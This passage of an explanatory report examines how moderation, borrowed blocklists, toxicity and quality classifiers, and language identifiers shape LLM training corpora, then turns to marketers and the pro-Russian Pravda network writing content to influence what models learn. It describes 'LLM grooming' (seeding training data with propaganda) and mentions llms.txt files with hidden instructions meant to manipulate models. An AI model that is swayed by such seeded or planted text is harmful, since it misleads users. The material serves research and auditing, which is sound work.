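Deleting a Reddit post early usually kept its link out of WebText. If a moderator had quickly removed the piano tuner's link to the hammer guide as self-promotion, the post would have been very unlikely to reach the required three karma. The guide would still have been online, and Common Crawl could still have found it through other links, but it would not have been in the Reddit-selected part of GPT-3's data.

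Moderation keeps a post or comment out of a crawl only if a moderator removes it before the crawler visits. In a hypothetical example, a crawler visits a discussion once, at a random time in the 30 days after someone adds a post.

| Time until deletion | Chance that the crawler collects the post |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.02% |
| 1 hour | 0.14% |
| 3 days | 10% |
| Never deleted | 100% |

Fast spam removal benefits even developers who don't know a forum's rules. Slow removal often comes too late, because a post stays in Common Crawl's archives once the crawler has collected it. Developers who gather forum posts themselves can choose when to do so. *Talking to the crowd*, for instance, waited at least 48 hours after each post before downloading its comments, by which time moderators had probably removed the most obvious spam.

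The same process passes on moderators' mistakes. About a fifth of all Reddit posts are removed, according to Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), who surveyed 907 users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason. People tend to defend their own posts, so these answers do not measure how often moderators are wrong, but they suggest that many of the removed posts were honest attempts to take part rather than commercial spam.

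Mistaken removals may also affect some groups more than others. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) surveyed social media users in the United States and found that conservative, transgender and Black users reported more removals than others. The conservative users had often lost posts that broke a site's rules, such as misinformation or hate speech, while the transgender and Black users had often lost posts about their identity or about racism, even though these posts followed the rules or fell into a grey area.

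The survey relied on people's own descriptions of posts that nobody else could check, and it did not trace the posts into any training data. If the pattern is right, deletions remove from a crawl both material that most developers would have filtered out anyway and first-hand accounts that they might have wanted. A developer who sees only the remaining posts cannot tell how much of each was removed.

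Newer Reddit posts are also harder to collect. Since 2024, Reddit has disallowed most crawlers in its robots.txt file and has licensed its content to companies including Google and OpenAI. Open corpora therefore depend increasingly on old posts and votes, while licensees can use new ones.

### GitHub stars and the quality of code

GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, lets users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. In 2022, the BigCode project, an international collaboration on open models, tested stars as a way to choose training code while developing a small model called SantaCoder.

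"SantaCoder: don't reach for the stars!" reports tests of how well models with 1.1 billion parameters wrote programs from descriptions. Each model was trained on Python, Java and JavaScript code, filtered in a different way. The researchers expected that keeping only files from projects with at least five GitHub stars would help, but the resulting model did significantly worse. Stricter removal of near-identical files, regardless of popularity, improved the results.

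Users give stars to whole projects, but the model learns from individual files. A famous project can contain thousands of dull configuration files, and a student's unstarred project may contain a clear solution to a common exercise. The filter also left much less code to learn from, so a lack of variety may have hurt the model even if the popular code was good.

SantaCoder is tiny by current standards, and a result from 2022 might not apply to much larger models. But the 2024 paper on OpenCoder, another open code model, reported a similar result. Filtering by stars made the training text easier to predict and the model less capable, which the paper attributed to the loss of variety. The earlier result for websites was similar, with text from only the most central hosts doing slightly worse than a random sample. Popularity seems more useful for excluding junk, or as one signal among several,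 than as the main test for selecting training data.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

Unlike votes and most deletions, moderation on the preprint server arXiv happens before publication. Researchers use arXiv to share papers without waiting for peer review, but volunteer moderators first check that each submission is genuine research of interest to specialists. Crawlers can't collect declined papers from the site. This screening affects training data because arXiv is among the sources that developers routinely add to web text, as Baack notes, to teach models scientific writing.

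On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. She explains that before AI tools, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond it. Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and moderators also had almost 9,000 support tickets to handle that month.

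arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, but it has seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of researchers splitting one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors send in many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. A limit on numbers is easy to apply because nobody has to detect which papers a machine wrote.

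The limit also affects careful authors, since it ignores quality and counts rejected papers. Avasthi (2026) argues that the amount of science entering the record should depend on how much is being done, but now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. She accepts that the volunteers have a serious problem, but thinks that researchers who work quickly with AI are still doing human science if they choose the questions and judge the results.

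Large teams can easily get around the limit. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as telescoper (2026) points out on an astrophysics blog. Each person can submit two papers a month, so a group of ten could submit 20. If the limit changes what arXiv contains, it will probably reduce the share of papers from prolific authors with few collaborators.

Total submissions to arXiv have not fallen so far under the author cap. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so daily submissions rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed the growth, but submissions also vary with the academic calendar, and one month of data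 is not enough to separate the two effects. The figures also don't include how many papers moderators accepted.

Some of arXiv's other recent rules could change its contents more. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. Since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. In May arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. The rule on review articles keeps out most writing that explains a field to newcomers, which would also be useful for training a model.

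If arXiv rejects or delays a paper, its authors can post it elsewhere. A developer who downloads scientific text in bulk from arXiv would then miss it. A copy on the author's own website would often be a PDF, and Common Crawl rarely collects PDFs.

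## Blocklists and classifiers that developers borrow

Many of the word lists, domain lists and classifiers that developers apply directly to their data were made for other purposes, such as controlling internet access in schools or moderating comments.

### A word list from an image library

C4's best-known filter uses a list from Shutterstock, a company that licenses stock photos. According to the accompanying file, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, Shutterstock used the list to filter autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. The company chose words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and admits that the answer is subjective. Wrongly blocking a word does little harm in autocomplete, since the user can still type it.

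Google applied the list much more harshly when it built C4, removing every page that contained even one listed word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skips this step. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%), because the removed pages were longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens against about 430 for the rest.

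Long pages are more likely to be removed because each extra word is another chance of a match. If one word in 10,000 happens to be on the list, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of removal and a 4,000-word page has a 33% chance.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among identity terms, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to lead to removal. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

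They also estimated which variety of English each document used, with a model based on 60 million US tweets and census data.

| Most likely variety | Removed by the word list | Share of finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The removal rates are very unequal, but the list is not the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. Judging by these figures, such documents would have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus without the list. The rest of the shortage arose earlier, on the web, in the crawl or in C4's other rules. The dialect model may also miss some of these documents because it was trained on tweets, which read differently from most web pages.

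Dodge and colleagues advise against word lists altogether. C4 still carries the effects of Shutterstock's list. According to *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor to that list, nobody maintains the original any more. Its maintainers merged many other lists into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages and ask native speakers to review them. Until that review is done, a developer who uses the new list may accidentally remove many more pages than with the original.

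### Domain lists for school networks

A university in Toulouse publishes lists of web addresses sorted by theme, such as adult content, gambling and blogs. Schools commonly use them to control internet access. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes a corpus called OSCAR, reports that Fabrice Prigent updates the lists two or three times a week and that both people and software add entries. The adult list had about 3.7 million entries.

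RefinedWeb and FineWeb also use the Toulouse lists. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a combined blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a second filter that scores the words in a page's address by severity. Both filters run before the software extracts any text, which saves computing time but means they can remove a page that no person or program has read.

RefinedWeb's makers also excluded Wikipedia, arXiv and other respected sources because they expected developers to add these separately. A blocklist may therefore include domains that nobody thought were bad.

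A Japanese team combined the Toulouse lists with its own rules, which blocked a whole host if even a very small share of its pages named a dating site or contained certain expressions. The team was more open than most about the drawbacks of blocking by domain. According to *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024), it chose to block too much rather than too little, and its list includes many harmless websites. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a training corpus than in a school, where a teacher can complain about a blocked site, because the site's owner will probably never find out that it is missing from the corpus.

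### Toxicity scores

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Perspective to help websites moderate comments. Perspective estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find a text toxic. A developer can discard every text above a chosen score. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* cites research that found Perspective's scores matched those of annotators who tended to see African American dialects as more toxic.

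Google controls Perspective, as it does SafeSearch. On Jigsaw's website *Perspective API*, Google announces that it will close the service after 31 December 2026 because demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Researchers will then be unable to rerun filters that depended on it, although the filtered corpora will still exist.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on English pages from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents, found mentions of people listed in the Wikidata database, and counted how many each filter removed. In the table, "postcolonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

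| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Perspective, score of 0.8 or more | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Hate speech classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

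The word list and the hate speech classifier removed women more often than men, while Perspective removed both at nearly the same rate. Part of the difference comes from what the tools were designed to detect. The occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations in the unfiltered text.

The choice of tool strongly affects what gets flagged. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, while Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. A third tool, profanity-check, flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Another word list, based on the hate speech database HateBase, most often matched terms such as "slave" and "married to".

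The quality classifiers were poor at removing harmful text. The one trained on OpenWebText, the open copy of OpenAI's Reddit-based corpus, discarded 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that other tools had flagged as harmful.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models. Early reports often did not mention harmful text, later ones described their filters in some detail, and many recent ones are vague again. The two researchers found no description of a harm filter in the reports on DeepSeek-V3 or Grok-2, for example, so outsiders cannot tell which of these tools the developers used.

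### Language identifiers

A language identifier guesses the language of a text, mostly from short sequences of letters or words. Google engineers built CLD2 and CLD3, which the Chrome browser has used to identify the language of web pages, and Facebook researchers built fastText. Developers set very different minimum scores for keeping a text. *AboutMe* lists minimums of 0.5 for the first LLaMA model and 0.65 for RefinedWeb, both with fastText, and 0.99 for C4 with langdetect. For RefinedWeb, language identification removed about half of all documents, and the quality rules removed 24% of what was left.

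These tools are less accurate on the web than the usual tests suggest. Common Crawl and several partners asked volunteers to mark which parts of real web pages were in a language they knew. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight identifiers on the resulting 373,230 lines in 109 languages and compared the results with those from older tests. The table gives F1 scores for five of the identifiers. F1 combines the share of a language's lines that a tool finds with the share of its guesses of that language that are right, and 100 is perfect. Each score covers only the languages the tool supports.

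| Tool | Professionally translated sentences | Bible text | Web text (CommonLID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 93.0 | 68.6 |
| fastText (a version for about 200 languages) | 92.2 | 43.8 | 72.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 44.6 | 68.0 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 73.8 | 79.3 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 42.8 | 66.2 |

GlotLID does well on Bible text because the Bible makes up most of its training data for many small languages. When developers use it to search the web for those languages, it tends to select religious pages. CLD2 has the best score on web text partly because it supports fewer languages, and they are mostly larger ones. On all the tests combined, limited to 76 languages that nearly all the tools support, GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 scored 84.7.

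Large language models did not solve the problem. On a group of African languages, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but running any large model over billions of pages would be far more expensive.

Even a low error rate can fill a small language's corpus with pages in other languages. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, and 100,000 of them are in the language a developer wants. A language identifier that finds 90% of those pages and wrongly accepts 0.1% of the others collects 90,000 pages in that language and about a million in other languages. If it wrongly accepts 0.006%, the average for GlotLID across 1,351 languages, 40% of the collected pages are still in other languages.

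CommonLID probably understates the problem. It used existing language identifiers to choose pages for the volunteers, since nobody could search random web pages for a rare language. The test therefore cannot include any kind of text that all those identifiers miss.

### How a classifier scores a page

The simplest quality classifiers, including GPT-3's, are linear, which means that they give each word or short phrase a weight. The weight is positive if the word points towards the reference corpus and negative if it points towards ordinary pages. The classifier adds up the weights and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

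z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the number of times a word appears, w is its weight and b is a fixed starting value. In an invented example, b is −0.5 and four words on the piano tuner's page have weights.

| Word | Weight | Times used | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| hammer | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| therefore | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| I | −0.2 | 5 | −1.0 |
| shop | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |

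The total is −0.7, which gives a score of 0.33. A developer with a threshold of 0.5 would drop the page. If the tuner rewrote the guide without using "I", the total would rise to 0.3 and the score to 0.57, so the page would stay even though its advice was the same. Both versions would pass at 0.25, the threshold for a similar classifier used to build the RedPajama corpus. Other developers keep a fixed share of pages, such as the top 10%, so whether a page stays also depends on how other pages score.

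The score does not measure how typical a page is of the reference corpus. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain, an ideal classifier compares how common a kind of page is in each set:

score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web))

If one kind of page makes up 1% of the reference corpus and 0.1% of the web, it scores 0.91. If another kind makes up 5% of both, it scores only 0.5, even though it is more typical of the reference corpus than the first kind. A page can therefore score high largely because it is unlike the rest of the web.

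### Whose writing GPT-3's filter preferred

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* tested its own copy of OpenAI's classifier on student newspapers, because they serve similar purposes across many kinds of community. The collection held 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high schools, matched by location to census data.

They compared 968 schools in a regression, a calculation that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Each of these differences went with an average score about one percentage point higher:

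- twice the local home values
- 17 percentage points more adults with a degree
- 14 percentage points more people living in urban areas
- four times as many students

By the study's figures, articles from a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than those from a school in a fully rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. However, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

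Subject matter made a bigger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The regression on schools did not control for topic, so richer schools may have scored better partly because their students wrote more about politics.

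The researchers then compared the scores with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. For 12,100 essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning non-fiction, and also lower than fan fiction. The filter gave higher scores to certain subjects and a formal style, neither of which is evidence of accuracy.

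### Ten filters and ten million websites

*AboutMe* extends the question from school newspapers to the wider web. The researchers took 10.3 million sites from Common Crawl that had a page about their owner, and used software to extract the owner's interests, occupation and location from that page. They then applied ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English, to another page from the same site. For most filters, they looked at the effects of dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and of keeping only the highest-scoring 10%.

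A filter that removed 10% of all pages would remove about 10% of each occupation's pages if it ignored occupation. At that setting, the copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. When set to keep only 10% of all pages, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers'. Occupations with less social prestige did slightly worse under all the quality classifiers.

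The filters mostly favored pages on the same subjects as their reference corpora. One trained on pages linked from Reddit favored news and software, while one trained on Wikipedia favored universities and film. A piano tuner's page advertising repairs would probably be treated more like a home inspector's page than a news correspondent's.

Nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals', although the researchers had expected organisations, with their editors and budgets, to do better. A set of simple rules from DeepMind's Gopher, for instance, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The researchers were also surprised that a country's economic output did not predict its scores.

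Location mattered most for the English filters. CLD2 removed pages from sites in Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from sites in Northern Europe. Some of these pages were in English but full of local names, and others mixed English with another language. Asian sites still scored lowest with all four language identifiers after the researchers controlled for topic.

The study tested each filter separately, while developers normally use several in a row. It also started with pages that fastText had already accepted as probably English, so it may underestimate how much English writing from Asia filtering removes.

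### Which of these filters developers still use

The two audits tested quality classifiers that developers introduced between 2020 and 2023. Gopher's rules and fastText's language identifier are still common, but newer projects have largely replaced the classifiers based on Wikipedia and Reddit links. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) lists Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models that use newer classifiers. Quality classifiers have also spread beyond English. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic model whose developers used one classifier for general quality and considered another for educational value.

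To build the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 3 to rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings. Developers usually keep pages that score at least 3.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much style affects these ratings. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across this classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia, between 5% and just over 7% of documents went from rejected to accepted. Some of these new decisions may have been correct, since the rewriting may have made some pages clearer.

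The original ratings are partly at fault. Human readers given the same instructions scored 100 documents 0.77 points lower on average than Llama did. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

### Classifiers that favour exam questions

Developers often judge a filter by how well the resulting model does on benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. If test questions and their answers leak onto the web and into the training data, a model can remember the answers instead of working them out. Some quality classifiers may worsen this problem, known as contamination.

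In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 items from three tests, complete with answers, among 99,965 ordinary web documents, then ranked the whole collection with four classifiers. DataComp-LM's classifier, trained partly on top-voted answers from a Reddit forum, placed every item from MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked test items highly, though less consistently.

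A developer who keeps only the top 5% of documents would keep all 25 of those items, and their share of the collection would rise twentyfold, from 0.025% to 0.5%. If the developer kept the top 10%, as DataComp-LM did, the items' share would rise tenfold. Exam questions with solutions closely match the question-and-answer style that this classifier scores highly.

Godey and colleagues also searched the training data of two earlier models from the Allen Institute for AI. They found the exact text of 1% of MMLU's questions in the data for OLMo 1 and 24% in the data for OLMo 2, whose developers had used the DataComp-LM classifier. The two datasets also differ in other ways, and some matches were too generic to mean much, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" Models from other developers also did better on the matched questions, so those questions may be easier or more widely copied.

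*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found much less overlap. It checked twelve benchmarks against samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora, and in nine benchmarks less than 0.3% of the items matched. The other three, including MMLU, had the most matches in FineWeb-Edu. The matches came from passages that the test writers had borrowed, not from leaked answers. A sample of a million documents will miss most leaks in a corpus of billions, so this result does not contradict the OLMo 2 figure. It suggests that shared text is often harmless, and that researchers should check for answers before they call a match contamination.

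### The case for filtering

The usual defence of filters is that they produce better models. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* accepts that its filters discard some useful text but argues that they remove far more noise. Experiments support the usual defence, at least for classifiers. When Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective samples, accuracy on a school science test generally rose. Sometimes a model trained on the selected web pages did better than one trained on the reference corpus.

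Yet very strict selection often made the models worse at predicting text from the reference corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these classifiers work mainly by removing bad pages, not by finding pages that resemble the good examples. That weakens the claim that the classifiers identify quality, though a filter that only removes bad pages is still useful.

The benefits are clearest on the tests that the filters suit best. In the same experiments, using the science test's own questions as the reference corpus gave the best results on that test. But contamination is unlikely to explain all of the gain. Godey and colleagues built a classifier that scores text for accuracy, clarity and good grammar, and it did not rank hidden test items especially highly. In a small trial on five benchmarks, text from its top 10% and text from FineWeb-Edu both led to better results than unfiltered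 text.

The second defence is that unfiltered text is also skewed. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, Western men appeared 3.84 times as often as Western women before any filtering. Shutterstock's word list raised this ratio only to 3.92, and the quality classifier trained on OpenWebText lowered it to 3.18. Wikidata lists more men than women, which exaggerates the starting gap, but the corpus would not have been balanced without the filters.

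The evidence therefore supports using some filter for noise, but gives little support to deleting whole pages over single words. The choice of classifier is less clear because it depends on what the developer wants from the model. Godey and colleagues' models generally did better than comparable ones in both French and English when another language model judged samples of their writing, but they lagged behind most of their rivals on benchmarks.

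## Writing for the filters: search marketers, propagandists and machine-written pages

Once people know what a filter selects for, some start writing for it, and the next crawl collects what they write. Search marketers have written for Google's rankings for decades. Their clients now want chatbots to recommend them too, so marketers have begun to study how pages get into training data.

### The link score as a marketing tool

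Common Crawl publishes harmonic centrality scores for more than 100 million domains, but the files are too large for most marketers to handle. *The Hidden Authority Signal* (Yesilyurt, 2026) introduced a free tool that looks up the scores of about 18 million domains over five periods between 2023 and 2025. Common Crawl has a similar tool for the top 1,000 domains.

In *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, Stephen Burns (2026), who leads web intelligence at Common Crawl, says marketers use the scores to compare clients with competitors, check whether new links have improved a client's rank, and decide which sites to seek links from. He correctly advises that one link from a well-connected site may help more than dozens from isolated ones. But he also describes a central domain as one that can reach many others in a few steps, when it is actually one that many others can reach.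 A marketer who responded by adding outgoing links would therefore gain nothing.

According to Burns, marketers reason that a higher score leads to more frequent crawling, more appearances in the archive and therefore more weight in training data. The last step is weak because developers delete duplicates, so a page that Common Crawl fetches every month does not count twelve times a year. A higher score helps more if it leads the crawler to fetch pages it would otherwise have skipped.

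### Common Crawl's guide to being visible

In June 2026 Common Crawl published *The AI Visibility Audit*, a free guide for marketers. Burns (2026) says in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* that its five checks take about 90 minutes with free tools. The marketing consultant Joe Youngblood explains each check in *How to Run an AI Visibility Audit* (2026).

| Check | What the site owner does |
|---|---|
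| Access | Reads robots.txt, then requests a page under CCBot's name and under a browser's name to see whether a firewall treats them differently |
| Coverage | Searches Common Crawl's index for the site's pages |
| Harmonic centrality | Looks up the domain's link score |
| Structured data | Checks the machine-readable labels that identify the business, its products and its authors |
| Server-side rendering | Checks that the text is in the page's original code, since CCBot does not run JavaScript |

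The first two checks and the last one can reveal obstacles. For example, if the piano tuner's site loads the hammer guide with JavaScript, CCBot may store an almost empty page. The labels in the fourth check are less certain to matter for training, since many developers extract only the main text from a page's code.

One marketer automated the audit and tried it on his own site. In *Common Crawl Published a Manual for Being Visible to AI*, he reports that Common Crawl collected two of his pages in August 2025 and 55 in July 2026. The July crawl included 42 of the 97 pages in his sitemap. Common Crawl had stored one article under an address with tracking codes from an old newsletter, because that was the link it had found.

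Burns sums up the guide's argument as "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model," which is too strong, because the largest AI companies have their own crawlers and a model can learn about a business from other people's pages. Burns himself noted in an earlier Common Crawl post, *From SEO to AIO* (2025), that reviews and forums still discuss brands that have opted out. Common Crawl also has an interest in the advice, because its archive improves when site owners unblock its crawler.

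The earlier post advises businesses to publish in English as well as their own language and to post their text on several sites, so that some of it survives filtering. If many businesses do this, future crawls will contain more English from places where people mostly speak other languages, and more duplicates for developers to remove.

Site owners also adopt techniques without evidence that anyone reads the result. One is llms.txt, a proposed file that gives language models a short guide to a site. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* collected 584,107 of these files. Website plugins had generated two thirds of them, and a few contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate a model. The analysis cites a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which found that 97% of the llms.txt files in the study had received no requests.

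### Does a higher link score change what a model says?

A chatbot can draw on text its model learned in training and on pages a search tool retrieves while it answers. Common Crawl's link score could affect the training text by changing what enters a corpus. The retrieved pages depend on a search engine, which may rank pages quite differently.

Most of the marketing evidence concerns retrieval, because it comes from counting the sources that chatbots cite. Burns reports preliminary results from Brie Moreau, a marketer who analysed two million citations. A page in first place on Google had a 46–48% chance of being cited by an AI system, compared with 19–20% for a page in tenth place. These results suggest that Google's ranking, or whatever makes pages rank well, matters for retrieval, but they don't show whether it matters for training.

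Supporters of the link score also point out that the most central domains, such as YouTube and Wikipedia, are among those that chatbots cite most often. Yet the second most central domain is googleapis.com, which ranks highly because websites load technical files from it. Yesilyurt acknowledges that nobody knows whether the score has any predictive value of its own, but he ends his article by calling it "one of the cleaner predictors of AI citations" and gives no supporting data.

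There is better evidence that the amount of text matters. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) cites several studies in which models recalled names roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in pretraining text, and recalled rare ones poorly. If a higher score brought many more pages about a company into a corpus, a model trained on it might recall the company better. But a few more pages from the company's own site would make little difference if thousands of other sites already discuss it.

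Models also don't always recommend the brands they have learned about. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that Google search interest was the best predictor of how prominently six models recommended a brand. Some rarely recommended brands appeared when a question described a need they met, so the models had already learned about them.

Later training can also change recommendations. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend several brands and pick one. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand. For running shoes, models most often named Nike but most often picked Brooks.

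Parikh then followed three open models through their stages of training. Pretraining had already linked the recommended brands with advice. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers, then raised the picked brand's share by 11 to 24 percentage points relative to the brand that models usually named. The training examples hardly mentioned these brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers for one model, the preferred answer named the picked brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the AI models that judged the answers passed on their own preferences, but has only partial evidence. All three open models came from one laboratory and were built in much the same way.

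A marketer therefore cannot infer from a recommendation that a site's link score helped produce it. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would involve training two otherwise identical models, one with the sites of a group of little-known companies and one without them, and questioning both with web search turned off.

### The Pravda network

Propagandists have a similar aim and publish on a much larger scale. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3 million articles a year and warned that these were probably entering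 training data. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit that tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by a Moscow-based network. The audit, Sadeghi and Blachez's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

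Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute this explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They think chatbots repeat such claims mainly because of data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim.

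Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, though these overlap with the first group. Four of them used the site to support a false claim. Most of the others warned readers about the claim or the source, but about a third of them presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". The citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, not in answers to questions about widely debunked claims.

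Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for choosing obscure ones. That criticism is fair if the aim is to estimate what ordinary users see, but the obscure questions are the relevant ones for someone asking about an obscure claim.

Two later audits looked at other sources of Russian propaganda. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation and found that about one in six supported or amplified the claims. The Global Disinformation Index tested two models on topics it chose because mainstream outlets did not cover them (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026).

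| Audit | Questions about | Answers repeating false or contested claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Three widely debunked claims and ten narrow ones | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI | Topics in data voids | 70% and 71% |

The audits used different models and counting rules, so the percentages do not show a trend. The very high rate for topics in data voids supports Alyukov and colleagues' explanation. But data voids and deliberate seeding can work together, as an article in Lawfare argues. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, while Pravda republishes almost everything. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without aiming at them.

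### Retrieved propaganda and learned propaganda

When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, it is usually because its search tool retrieved the page. The model may not have seen the page in training, and a better search filter could fix the problem without retraining. None of the four audits separates retrieved text from learned text well enough to show that Pravda affected a model's training.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl, reported Pravda content in the archive and signs that models had been trained on it. Developers' filters may still remove much of this content. Even if all 3.6 million articles from 2024 were in a single crawl the size of November 2026's, they would make up only 0.16% of its pages, though they could still dominate a subject that hardly anyone else writes about.

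Common Crawl's per-domain limits probably keep the share lower, since many of the network's sites, such as nato.news-pravda.com, are subdomains of one domain. Removing near-duplicates would also catch repeated articles in the same language, though it could miss translations.

Some developers now exclude the Pravda network by name. In another direct use of outside judgement, the team behind TildeOpen, a European language model, removed domains under EU sanctions and the Pravda network from its training data (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

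Blocking known propaganda domains misses propaganda published elsewhere. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used trained readers to label 2,183 search results in nine languages. A domain blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model, which classified pages by their text, did better, with an F1 score of 0.73 out of 1. Smaller models often misclassified pages about a narrative as endorsing it, so a developer who used one to filter training data could remove fact-checks by mistake.

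### How much of the new web machines write

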